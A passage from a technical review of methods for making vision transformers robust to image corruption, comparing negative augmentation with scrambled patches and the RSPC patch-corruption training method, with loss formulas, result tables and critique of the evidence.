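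The human results suggest that the answer depends on the size of the pieces. On a 3 by 3 grid, people keep almost all of their accuracy, so it would be wrong to treat the image as meaningless. On much finer grids, the original label is harder to justify, but neither group measured how fine the grid must be before people stop recognising the object. Dirt on a camera lens is a practical problem, but cameras don't normally rearrange a scene into squares, so tolerance of shuffling matters mainly for what it indicates about a model's behaviour on other images.

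The evidence on that point is mixed. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT on Stylized ImageNet to make it rely on shape, it lost its advantage over a similarly trained ResNet on shuffled images. This fits the view that tolerance of shuffling comes partly from cues other than overall shape. But these models scored poorly on ImageNet-C, so there is no sign that relying on shape made them more robust in general. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP's transformer tolerated the 6 by 6 shuffle best and was also the closest to people overall. So at that block size, high tolerance doesn't by itself indicate that a model ignores what people see.

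## Training a vision transformer not to recognise scrambled images

Qin and colleagues used their argument about non-robust features to design a training method that penalises a ViT for recognising scrambled images. With this penalty, their models gained between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet-C and usually a little on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The changes are small, but nearly all are improvements. It is less clear that the models improved because they relied less on non-robust features.

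### Where the idea came from

Negative augmentation was first used to train image generators. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) gave the discriminator damaged photographs as additional fakes. One of their methods, Jigsaw, cuts a photograph into quarters and shuffles them.

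They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, FID was 18.64 without augmentation and 12.61 when Jigsaw images were added as extra fakes. When the same images were counted as real, FID rose to 98.09, presumably because the generator learned to produce jumbled pictures. Horizontally flipped images had the opposite effect, with an FID of 16.65 when counted as real and 124.32 when counted as fake, since a mirrored photograph still looks plausible.

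Sinha and colleagues also made fakes with Cutout, which here covers between a ninth and a quarter of the image with a rectangle of uniform colour. This improved the score to 14.69. Treating these images as fakes makes sense for a discriminator, which only has to judge whether a picture looks like an undamaged photograph. It should reject a photograph of a dog with a grey rectangle over its back, but a classifier should still recognise the dog.

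*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered views of one image and dissimilar vectors for different images. Ge, Mishra and colleagues also trained it to produce dissimilar vectors for an image and a scrambled copy of it, which they made by cutting patches 16 to 72 pixels wide from random places in the image and tiling them. A factor α in the loss sets how strongly training pushes these two vectors apart.

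On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, α = 2 raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 77.9% to 79.4% on intact images and from 43.1% to 45.1% on corrupted ones. A stronger penalty, α = 3, raised accuracy on sketches further but lowered accuracy on intact images to 75.6%, below the baseline. Accuracy on dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, although the network still recognised almost every dog as a dog. Fur helps to distinguish breeds, so a model that stops using texture loses useful information. On the full ImageNet, the benefit for corrupted images nearly vanished, with the mean corruption error falling from 87.7 to 87.6 in a single run.

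### How the penalty works

Qin and colleagues applied the idea to supervised training. Each training step computes L_clean on a batch of ordinary images and L_neg on a copy of each image scrambled with P-Shuffle, P-Rotate or P-Infill, then updates the weights to lower L_clean + λ L_neg. If the recipe includes a positive augmentation such as Rand-Augment, the scrambling comes after it.

Qin and colleagues apply the penalty in both pre-training, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, and fine-tuning, with images of 384 by 384. For ViT-B/16, P-Shuffle moves 32-pixel blocks in pre-training and 64-pixel blocks in fine-tuning, while P-Rotate turns 16-pixel and then 32-pixel blocks. P-Infill overwrites 60 of 196 patches in pre-training and 216 of 576 in fine-tuning. They tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for λ, and 1.5 usually worked best on held-out images.

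The negative loss comes in three forms. The simplest, the uniform loss, is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and an even spread over all *K* classes. For one scrambled image it is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\,\ln p_k$$

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class *k*. With 1,000 classes, an even prediction costs ln 1000, or about 6.91, which is the lowest possible value. A prediction with 90% on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other 999 costs about 9.20. The difference of 2.29, multiplied by a λ of 1.5, adds 3.4 to the total. By comparison, a model that gives the correct class of an intact image a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of only 0.105, so confident answers on scrambled images are expensive.

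The loss is the same whichever class receives the 90%. Its derivative with respect to the score of class *k* (before the softmax) is p_k − 1/K, so training lowers the score of any class whose probability is above 1/K, here 0.1%, and raises the others. *Outlier exposure*, a technique from 2018, already added the same cross-entropy term for outlier images, as *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes. Qin and colleagues make their outliers from the training images.

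The L2 loss sets no target for the scrambled image. It rewards distance between the prediction *p* for the intact image and the prediction p̃ for its scrambled copy:

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\lVert p - \tilde{p} \rVert_2$$

Oddly, the L2 loss is lowest when the model is confidently wrong about the scrambled image rather than unsure. Suppose the model is certain that the intact image shows a dog. The distance between its two predictions is almost exactly 1 if it spreads its prediction for the scrambled copy evenly across the classes, but √2, or about 1.41, if it is certain that the copy shows a car. The larger distance gives the lower loss.

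Qin and colleagues report that all three losses bring accuracy on scrambled images close to random guessing, and conclude that the models now behave like people on these images. A person shown a scrambled image of a dog would hesitate to name anything, but a model with near-random accuracy could be either unsure or confidently wrong. Accuracy therefore can't support their conclusion for the L2 loss.

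The contrastive loss works on the vectors from the layer before the classifier. For each image *i* in a batch *B*, let P_i be the other images of the same class and Q_i all the images to compare it with. The loss is

$$L_{\text{neg}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in Q_i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images *i* and *j*, and τ is a temperature. The loss falls when images of the same class have similar vectors and all other pairs have dissimilar ones. In the ordinary version, Q_i contains the rest of the batch. Qin and colleagues add the scrambled copies of all the images. With their pre-training batch of 4,096 images and 1,000 classes, a typical image has about four others of its own class to match and over 8,000 to differ from, half of them scrambled.

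### How large the gains are

The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/16 in per cent. For each training recipe, it shows the uniform or L2 penalty that did best on ImageNet-C.

| Recipe | Penalty | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| Plain | P-Rotate, uniform | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| Rand-Augment | none | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
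| Rand-Augment | P-Rotate, L2 | 79.1 | 7.9 | 56.7 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | none | 78.8 | 7.7 | 57.8 | 24.9 |
| AugMix | P-Rotate, L2 | 79.0 | 8.3 | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k | none | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k | P-Shuffle, L2 | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

Choosing the best penalty after seeing the results somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Averaged over all six combinations of scrambling and loss, the gain on ImageNet-C is 0.9 points with Rand-Augment and 0.7 with AugMix. The published gain for Rand-Augment with P-Rotate and the uniform loss is misprinted as 0.8 points. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.4%, a gain of 1.2 points, and the separate results for the five severities confirm the larger figure.

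Other changes to training raise accuracy far more. AugMix alone raises the plain model's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 7 points, and pre-training on ImageNet-21k raises the Rand-Augment model's by 12 points. Qin and colleagues removed the transformations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions from both AugMix and Rand-Augment, but Amerehi and Healy (2024) point out in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* that some of the remaining transformations may still resemble those corruptions.

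The largest gain came on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset of small images in 100 classes. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on it with P-Shuffle and the uniform loss. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.6% on intact images and from 74.6% to 77.0% on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of the dataset. Errors on corrupted images fell by about 9%, compared with 2% to 3% for the ImageNet models in the table.

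According to the paper's abstract, the method "consistently improves robustness" in more than 20 settings. This is nearly true. The 26 ImageNet settings give 78 comparisons with a matching baseline on the three robustness sets. Accuracy rose in 72 of them, stayed level in four and fell in two, both on ImageNet-R. With Rand-Augment, P-Shuffle and the L2 loss, it fell from 23.0% to 22.6%. With ImageNet-21k pre-training and the contrastive loss, adding P-Shuffle lowered it from 39.2% to 38.6%, slightly below the model trained with no extra loss.

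These comparisons aren't independent, because many share a baseline. If the single Rand-Augment model was slightly weak by chance, all six penalties tested against it would look better than they are. Qin and colleagues trained repeated models only for the ImageNet-21k setting, with four runs each of the baseline and the L2 penalty. The standard deviation on ImageNet-C was below 0.1 points, so the gain of 0.8 there is very unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet-A it was 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as large as some of the gains in the other settings. No other group seems to have repeated the experiments.

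### What causes the gains?

The contrastive results show how much a loss can help without scrambled images. The next table gives ImageNet-C accuracy in per cent, again with the best scrambling method for each recipe.

| Recipe | No extra loss | Uniform or L2, scrambled images | Contrastive, no scrambled images | Contrastive, scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.8 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
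| Rand-Augment | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| AugMix | 57.8 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k | 67.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

With Rand-Augment, the contrastive loss and P-Rotate together add 3.2 points, but the contrastive loss alone adds 2.4. The split is similar for the plain and AugMix recipes. In all three, a contrastive loss without scrambled images beats the best uniform or L2 penalty that uses them. Only the ImageNet-21k models reverse this order. Qin and colleagues recommend the contrastive version because it performs best, but most of its benefit on ImageNet-1k does not come from the scrambled images.

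The two effects also overlap. Scrambled images alone improve the Rand-Augment recipe by up to 1.5 points, but by at most 0.8 when the contrastive loss is already used. With P-Shuffle, that smaller gain falls to 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and zero on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Perhaps both losses partly correct the same weakness, such as overconfidence or poorly separated classes.

#### Larger batches and general regularisation

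Because every image comes with a scrambled copy, the model processes twice as many images per step. To check whether this alone could explain the gain, Qin and colleagues doubled the plain model's batch from 4,096 to 8,192 images. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0% on ImageNet and from 20.3% to 19.3% on ImageNet-R, so they ruled out the larger batch as the explanation.

The control that doubled the batch size is weaker than it looks because it kept the number of epochs at 300, which halved the number of weight updates. This may be why accuracy fell. The negative loss adds computation to each update but leaves the number of updates unchanged. A fairer control would use the same extra computation for something else, such as a second positively augmented copy of each image.

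Another possibility is that the uniform loss makes the model less confident in general. Label smoothing also discourages extreme predictions, and Qin and colleagues used almost none of it (a strength of 0.0001 in pre-training). They did not test this possibility by applying the uniform loss to images of pure noise, which contain no fur or feathers to unlearn. If noise improved robustness as much as scrambled images do, the scrambled patches would not be the reason for the improvement.

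Much of the plain model's gain looks like general improvement, because it improved on intact images too. The P-Rotate penalty with the uniform loss cut its errors by 2.7% on ImageNet and 3.3% on ImageNet-C. The results with Rand-Augment and the L2 loss are better evidence of a gain specific to robustness, because accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 1.5 points while accuracy on intact images stayed at 79.1%.

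#### Seams and texture

A model could also satisfy the penalty by detecting the straight seams between scrambled blocks and no longer recognising images that contain them, while treating intact images as before. Ge and colleagues raised this concern about their own method and found evidence against it. They had also generated a texture image from each photograph, using software that leaves no such grid of seams. Training against tiled patches with α = 2 also lowered the average similarity between photographs and their texture images from 0.41 to 0.35, so the network had learned to do more than detect seams.

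The best comparable evidence for Qin and colleagues' transformers comes from the cue-conflict test, whose images have no block seams. The P-Rotate penalty lowered the plain model's texture bias from 71.7% to 66.5% with the uniform loss and to 67.2% with the L2 loss. In the ImageNet-21k setting with P-Shuffle, texture bias fell from 57.5% to 56.4% with the uniform loss and to 54.7% with the L2 loss. Both times, the loss that reduced texture bias more also gave the larger gain on ImageNet-C. This is expected if the explanation is right, but two cases are too few to rule out chance. Even with the penalty, about two thirds of the plain model's texture-or-shape answers still match the texture.

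There is some independent evidence that these cues are fragile. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that networks trained on shuffled patches were more accurate on ordinary photographs than networks trained on stylised images, but less robust. However, a less texture-biased model doesn't necessarily pay more attention to arrangement. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a model that had acquired a shape bias from Stylized ImageNet responded to shuffled and rotated patches much as the baseline did.

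Qin and colleagues also show attention maps for ImageNet-R images that the standard ViT got wrong and the P-Rotate model got right. The standard ViT mistook a cartoon axolotl for a goldfish, which has a similar colour, and a starfish for an ocarina. In both cases its attention was already on the object, so better attention can't explain the corrections. These are selected examples, given without a count of how often the penalty fixes or causes such errors.

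#### Does the block size matter?

If the benefit comes from suppressing cues that people can't use, scrambling should help only when the blocks are small enough to make the object unrecognisable. Qin and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 96 pixels, and the results differed by less than half a point on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. In a 384 by 384 image, 96-pixel blocks form a 4 by 4 grid. Judging by Burgert and colleagues' results with human participants, people would probably still recognise most objects scrambled this way.

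Qin and colleagues present the insensitivity to block size as a practical advantage, since nobody has to tune the setting. But it fits poorly with their explanation, because the penalty seems to work about as well when it also suppresses cues that people use. The test is coarse, though, because the gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are often only half a point to a point. Differences of up to half a point could therefore hide a real effect of block size.

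### When to apply the penalty, and what it costs

Qin and colleagues tested the penalty in each stage of training separately. With Rand-Augment, P-Shuffle and the uniform loss on ImageNet-1k, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.2% to 55.3% when they used the penalty only in fine-tuning. It rose to 56.2% when they used the penalty only in pre-training, and using it in both stages gave the same result. Using the penalty in pre-training alone therefore gave the whole gain, but pre-training takes more compute than fine-tuning.

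The results differ for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Applying the L2 loss only during fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 67.2% to 67.9%, applying it only during pre-training raised it to 67.5%, and applying it in both stages raised it to 68.0%. On ImageNet-R, applying it only during fine-tuning gave just 0.3 of the 0.9 points gained by using it in both stages. Both the loss and the dataset differ from the earlier experiments, so it is unclear which of them makes training on scrambled images effective during fine-tuning. The 2.4-point gain on CIFAR-100 also came from applying the method only during fine-tuning, to a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

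The scrambling takes little time, but the extra pass through the model roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Qin and colleagues don't report their total computation. Their ImageNet-21k pre-training processes about 1.3 billion images (90 epochs of about 14 million), while fine-tuning processes about 10 million (20,000 steps of 512). Doubling the computation for fine-tuning therefore adds little compared with pre-training, even allowing for the larger images. The finished classifier runs at normal speed because it doesn't need scrambled copies. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, avoid retraining by using scrambled patches at test time.

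### Do the gains grow with severity?

Qin and colleagues conclude that negative augmentation is especially useful for highly corrupted data. Its gains in percentage points tend to grow as corruption gets worse, but a model also makes more errors on badly corrupted images, so there are more to correct. The table shows percentage accuracy with P-Rotate and the uniform loss, and the share of errors that the penalty removes.

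| Severity | Rand-Augment | With penalty | Errors removed | AugMix | With penalty | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 2.4% | 71.4 | 71.7 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 2.5% | 65.2 | 65.7 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 2.6% | 60.5 | 61.1 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 3.5% | 51.9 | 52.7 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 2.3% | 40.2 | 41.4 | 2.0% |

With Rand-Augment, the gain rises from 0.7 points at severity 1 to 1.5 at severity 5, but the share of errors removed is almost the same at both severities. With AugMix, that share doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%, so the claim holds better there. The gains behind this trend are small enough for rounding to matter, as a gain of 0.3 points could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.4 before rounding. P-Infill with the L2 loss is an exception. When added to Rand-Augment, it gained 0.1 points at severity 1 and lost 0.1 at severity 5.

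### A possible conflict with tolerance of occlusion

The method deliberately removes a transformer's tolerance of shuffled patches. Naseer and colleagues attributed this tolerance to the same adaptive attention weights that let the model tolerate missing patches. If they are right, training a model to fail on shuffled images might also make it worse at handling blank or corrupted patches. Qin and colleagues did not test their trained models on images with blanked, noisy or replaced patches, and no later study seems to have done so. Results on ImageNet-C don't answer this question, because it corrupts the whole image.

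Dai and colleagues' CODI model coped better than DINOv2 with missing patches and was also slightly but consistently more accurate on shuffled ones, which hints that the two tolerances are related. But training that reduces a model's tolerance of shuffling need not reduce its tolerance of missing patches. A model could learn not to recognise images that show signs of shuffling, such as seams all over the image, and still ignore a few blank patches.

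P-Infill creates a more direct conflict. It overwrites 31% of the patches in pre-training and 37.5% in fine-tuning, always in the centre, and the uniform loss is then lowest when the prediction is spread evenly over all classes. But the outer part of the image stays in place, and if the image shows a large dog, that part can include its ears, legs and tail. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 70% may well be right, yet its loss is 1.2 higher than that of a model with an even prediction. DeiT-S's results in the PatchDrop test suggest that a model can often classify an image correctly from only two thirds of it.

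Positive augmentation does the opposite with similar images, training the model to keep recognising them. *PatchDropout* (2022) trained models with randomly chosen patches removed and the labels unchanged. These models were more robust to missing information in every case tested. A model might be able to learn both to recognise images with missing patches and not to recognise P-Infill images, since a missing patch looks different from one filled with background. Real obstructions are harder to distinguish from P-Infill. A hedge in front of a car, for example, fills the middle of the picture with content that also appears around the edges, which is very close to what P-Infill produces.

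Salient PatchDrop, which blanks the patches that hold most of the object, would be a good first test of this risk because it requires no further training. *TdAttenMix* (2025) uses the salient, non-salient and random versions of PatchDrop to test a method that mixes images and labels. DeiT-S trained with this method beat the standard DeiT-S at every level of occlusion. Running the same test on models trained with P-Shuffle, P-Rotate and P-Infill would show whether the penalty does harm and whether P-Infill does the most harm. A second test should fill the patches with texture instead of black, because Gijzen and colleagues found foliage and rubble much harder for a transformer than a grey cover.

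Until somebody runs these tests, P-Infill is the easiest part of the method to leave out. P-Rotate matched or beat it on ImageNet-C in five of the six settings that allow a direct comparison, and trailed by 0.3 points in the sixth. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which adapts a model using damaged copies of test images, also got better results from shuffling patches than from covering the centre. P-Shuffle and P-Rotate keep nearly all of the image's content, so they don't directly train the model not to recognise partly hidden objects.

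## Training a vision transformer to ignore corrupted patches

Negative augmentation trains a model not to recognize scrambled images. *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) takes the opposite approach. Its method, RSPC, replaces a tenth of an image's patches with noise and trains the model to process the damaged image much as it processes the intact one. On ImageNet-C, RSPC lowers the mean corruption error by 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as negative augmentation does without its contrastive loss.

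### Patches of noise do more harm than black squares

In *Supplementary for "Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions"* (2023), Guo and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the patches with noise. This cut the accuracy of two strong transformers from 82.6% to 71.4% and from 83.9% to 73.7%. DeiT-B had lost only about six points in the PatchDrop test, with half of its patches blanked out. The models differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that tolerance of black squares doesn't carry over to noise.

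The effect of noise also depends on whether it replaces a patch or is added to it. A small transformer gave the correct class of one image a probability of 63.8%. Guo and colleagues altered the same 10% of the image's patches in three ways. Adding noise at the highest severity in ImageNet-C lowered the probability by 2.5 points, in line with Gu and colleagues' finding that a few corrupted patches have little effect. Replacing the patches with noise lowered it to 17.3%, and optimising their pixels against the model lowered it to 3.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the content that survives under added noise, which the model can still relate to the neighbouring patches.

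The researchers wanted to train against the worst kind of damage, but that meant optimising pixels at every training step, and five optimisation steps per image make training take about five times as long. They replaced the patch with noise instead, which takes almost no computation to produce and does much of the same harm.

### The RVT and FAN baselines

Guo and colleagues mainly applied RSPC to two transformers that other groups had already designed for robustness.

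In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) built RVT by changing one component of a tiny DeiT at a time and keeping the changes that helped. RVT divides the image into patches with a few convolutional layers instead of a single linear projection, adds a convolution to the feed-forward network, and averages all tokens at the end instead of using a class token. The full version also multiplies each attention score by a learned number that depends only on the positions of the two patches. It adds patch-wise augmentation during training, which crops, flips or adds faint noise to individual patches, each with a probability of 10%. Together these two additions lowered the mean corruption error from 58.2 to 57.0 in the tiny model and from 47.3 to 46.8 in the base model.

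The RVT models in the RSPC study have the same ImageNet-C errors and parameter counts as these full versions, so their training already included mildly altered patches. They also follow DeiT's other training settings, which include random erasing. Any gain from RSPC is therefore in addition to the effects of altered patches and random erasing.

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FAN, which adds attention over channels, the entries of the token vectors, to the usual attention between tokens. Channel attention compares how each channel varies across the image with the average of all channels, and uses the result to scale the channel by a factor between 0 and 1. A small FAN had a mean corruption error of 47.7, compared with 56.2 for a similar transformer without channel attention, although FAN had about a quarter more parameters.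 RSPC builds on the hybrid version of FAN, whose early stages are convolutional blocks from ConvNeXt.

### How the training works

RSPC builds the corrupted image x̂ from the original *x* with a mask *M* and random noise *δ*:

$$\hat{x} = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \delta$$

The mask is 1 for patches that stay and 0 for patches replaced with noise. At the default ratio of 10%, noise replaces about 20 of the 196 patches.

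Accuracy depends heavily on which 20 patches are corrupted. When Guo and colleagues tried 100 random masks per image on the tiny RVT, accuracy ranged from about 60% to 75%. RSPC therefore trains a second, very small network, the corruption model, to pick the most harmful patches. This network applies a convolution with a 16 by 16 window and a fully connected layer, and a threshold then selects the top 10% of patches. The threshold gives no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. RSPC uses the usual remedy of applying the threshold when computing the mask but treating it as a smooth step when computing gradients.

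"Harmful" here means that the damage changes the classifier's internal features. If F_l(x) stands for the features after attention layer *l* in a model with *L* such layers, the alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert F_l(x)-F_l(\hat{x})\rVert_2$$

It is the distance between the features of the intact and the corrupted image, averaged over the layers. The classifier *F* and the corruption model *C* pull it in opposite directions:

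$$\min_F \max_C \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{ce}}(x) + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}}(x,\hat{x})\right]$$

where L_ce is the cross-entropy on the intact image and λ is 0.005. If the distances in a model with two layers were 30 and 50, the alignment loss would be 40 and would add 0.2 to the total.

In each training step, the corruption model picks which patches to fill with fresh noise. The classifier processes both the original and the corrupted image and updates its weights to lower the total loss, while the corruption model updates its own to raise the alignment loss. As the classifier learns to do without certain patches, the corruption model can pick others. In the published examples, it mostly covers key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes. According to Dai and colleagues, transformers trained without labels also concentrate on patches of this kind.

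RSPC uses the label only for the intact image. Ordinary positive augmentation would also train the model to answer "husky" for the damaged photograph, whereas RSPC trains it to match the features it computes for the intact one. If the model mistakes the husky in the intact photograph for a wolf, the alignment loss trains it to repeat the mistake on the damaged one.

The alignment loss also doesn't account for whether the damage has removed the object. If noise covers the whole of a small bird, the loss still trains the model to produce the features of a bird, which it can then infer only from the branch and the sky. That would encourage the model to use background cues, and the effect would grow with the number of patches covered. This may be one reason why a low ratio works best. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ratios of up to 50%, Guo and colleagues found the highest robustness at 10%.

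### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

The table shows each model before and after RSPC. The last column uses ImageNet-P, a dataset by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip rate measures how often a model's prediction changes between frames, relative to AlexNet. Accuracy is in per cent, and lower is better in the last three columns.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C error without noise types | ImageNet-P flip rate |
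|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 79.2 → 79.5 | 14.6 → 16.5 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 58.9 → 57.5 | 39.1 → 38.0 |
| FAN-T-Hybrid | 80.1 → 80.3 | 21.9 → 23.6 | 58.3 → 57.2 | 59.8 → 58.4 | 38.3 → 37.3 |
| RVT-S | 81.9 → 82.2 | 25.7 → 27.9 | 49.4 → 48.4 | 51.6 → 50.4 | 35.2 → 34.3 |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 83.5 → 83.6 | 33.9 → 36.8 | 48.5 → 47.5 | 50.7 → 49.4 | 34.5 → 33.5 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 → 82.8 | 28.5 → 32.1 | 46.8 → 45.7 | 49.8 → 48.5 | 31.9 → 31.0 |
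| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 → 84.2 | 39.6 → 41.1 | 46.1 → 44.5 | 48.1 → 46.8 | 31.3 → 30.0 |

Every figure improves. RSPC trains on patches of noise, but it also helps against other kinds of corruption. When Guo and colleagues excluded the three noise corruptions from the error calculation, the gain was larger in five of the six models. On the tiny RVT, snow, frost and fog were among the types with a clear improvement. Plainer transformers benefit too, with the error falling from 71.1 to 69.7 for DeiT-Ti and from 62.0 to 61.0 for Swin-T.

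For CIFAR, Guo and colleagues trained the small models from scratch. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-S | 97.21 → 97.73 | 92.35 → 94.14 | 84.13 → 84.81 | 73.43 → 74.94 |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 97.69 → 98.06 | 93.14 → 94.59 | 84.92 → 85.30 | 74.19 → 75.72 |

On CIFAR-10-C, RSPC removed more than a fifth of the errors. It also removed 16% to 19% of the errors on intact CIFAR-10 images, so most of that improvement doesn't seem specific to corruption. On CIFAR-100, errors fell by about 6% on corrupted images and by 3% to 4% on intact ones.

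#### How firm are the ImageNet-C gains?

A one-point gain is so small that the choice of baseline matters. Zhou and colleagues' own paper reports lower ImageNet-C errors for FAN than the RSPC study does, 45.2 for the base hybrid and 47.8 for the small one. Against those figures, RSPC's gain shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.7 for the base model and from 1.0 to 0.3 for the small one.

The RVT baseline raises a similar doubt. In *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust image classifiers, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained the small RVT without any new method and got an error of 48.22, compared with 49.42 for the published weights. This improvement is slightly larger than the full point that RSPC gained on the same model. On ImageNet-A, however, retraining added only 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with 2.2 for RSPC, so the ImageNet-A result is the more convincing of the two for this model.

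The best defence of the ImageNet-C gains is that Guo and colleagues trained several variants of the method themselves, and some improved more than others.

### Which parts of the method matter

The next table lists the variants. The one in the second row trains on both intact and corrupted images, which is positive augmentation without an alignment loss.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
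|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | standard | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | intact and corrupted images | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | alignment, random patches | 84.1 | 45.6 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | alignment, selected patches (RSPC) | 84.2 | 44.5 |
| RVT-B | standard | 82.6 | 46.8 |
| RVT-B | alignment, selected patches dropped | 82.8 | 46.3 |
| RVT-B | alignment, patches selected to raise cross-entropy | 82.7 | 46.2 |
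| RVT-B | alignment, selected patches (RSPC) | 82.8 | 45.7 |

The second and third rows improve on the baseline by only 0.3 and 0.5 points, so a fresh training run does not seem to be enough to produce the gain. Selecting the patches adds another 1.1 points, about two thirds of the total gain, so the corruption model appears to be the most important part of RSPC. These are single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little.

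Noise also works better than dropping the patches. Guo and colleagues attribute this to dropped patches having too little effect on the features, which fits the finding that transformers already tolerate missing patches well. The choice of target for the corruption model matters about as much. Error was half a point lower when the model selected patches because corrupting them changed the features in all layers than when it selected them because corrupting them made the final answer worse.

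The supplement also tests the trained models on patches of noise, the same kind of corruption used in training. RSPC raised RVT-B's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.6% when a random 10% of patches were replaced, and from 61.4% to 64.1% when the corruption model picked the patches. The second result is still almost 19 points below the model's accuracy on intact images, so RSPC recovers only about an eighth of the accuracy lost when the corruption model picks the patches.

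RSPC also helps a little against adversarial attacks, although its noise is not optimised pixel by pixel. It raised RVT-B's accuracy from 69.3% to 70.9% under Patch-Fool, an attack that optimises the pixels of a single patch, and from 29.9% to 30.8% under PGD, which makes small changes to the whole image.

### Does steadier attention explain the gains?

Guo and colleagues believe RSPC works because it makes attention more stable. They used cosine similarity to compare the attention maps for an intact image with those for the same image after noise had replaced 10% of its patches. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with identical proportions and 0 for maps that don't overlap. In one example, the similarity averaged over the layers was 0.43 for the tiny RVT and 0.91 after RSPC. Similarities also rose across the ImageNet validation set, including the lowest ones.

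The steadier attention maps confirm that the training works as intended. The alignment loss directly rewards similar features after every attention layer, and each layer computes its attention from the previous layer's features, so the loss comes close to rewarding steady attention itself. The maps don't establish that steadier attention lowers the error on fog or on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. A useful control would be to align only the features just before the classifier. If that reduced the error as much, the attention maps in between would matter less than the explanation requires.

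Selecting patches by their effect on all layers worked better than selecting them by their effect on the final prediction alone, which is some evidence for the explanation. But the difference was half a point and comes from one model.

### What the training costs

The corruption model adds little computation to training. According to Guo and colleagues, it produces a corrupted image about 80 times faster than a single step of adversarial optimisation, which has to run the whole classifier forwards and backwards. Running the classifier on two versions of every image adds more, and should roughly double the computation per training step, as negative augmentation does. The finished model runs at its normal speed because it no longer needs the corruption model.

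Guo and colleagues compare RSPC with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, on the base FAN model. RSPC took much less time to train on 32 GPUs and had lower error on ImageNet-C. It also preserved accuracy on clean images, while TRADES reduced it considerably. TRADES is designed to resist small, optimised changes to pixels, so it is not the strongest baseline for corrupted images.

### Simpler ways to train on damaged patches

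Random erasing is the simplest relative of RSPC. Methods of this kind tend to improve accuracy on clean images without making a model more robust to noise and blur. The closest test of this in the RSPC study is a variant that trains on both intact and noise-covered images, scattering the damage over many patches instead of erasing one block. It lowered the ImageNet-C error by only 0.3 points. The baselines already use random erasing, so this is the gain from adding more damage of a similar kind.

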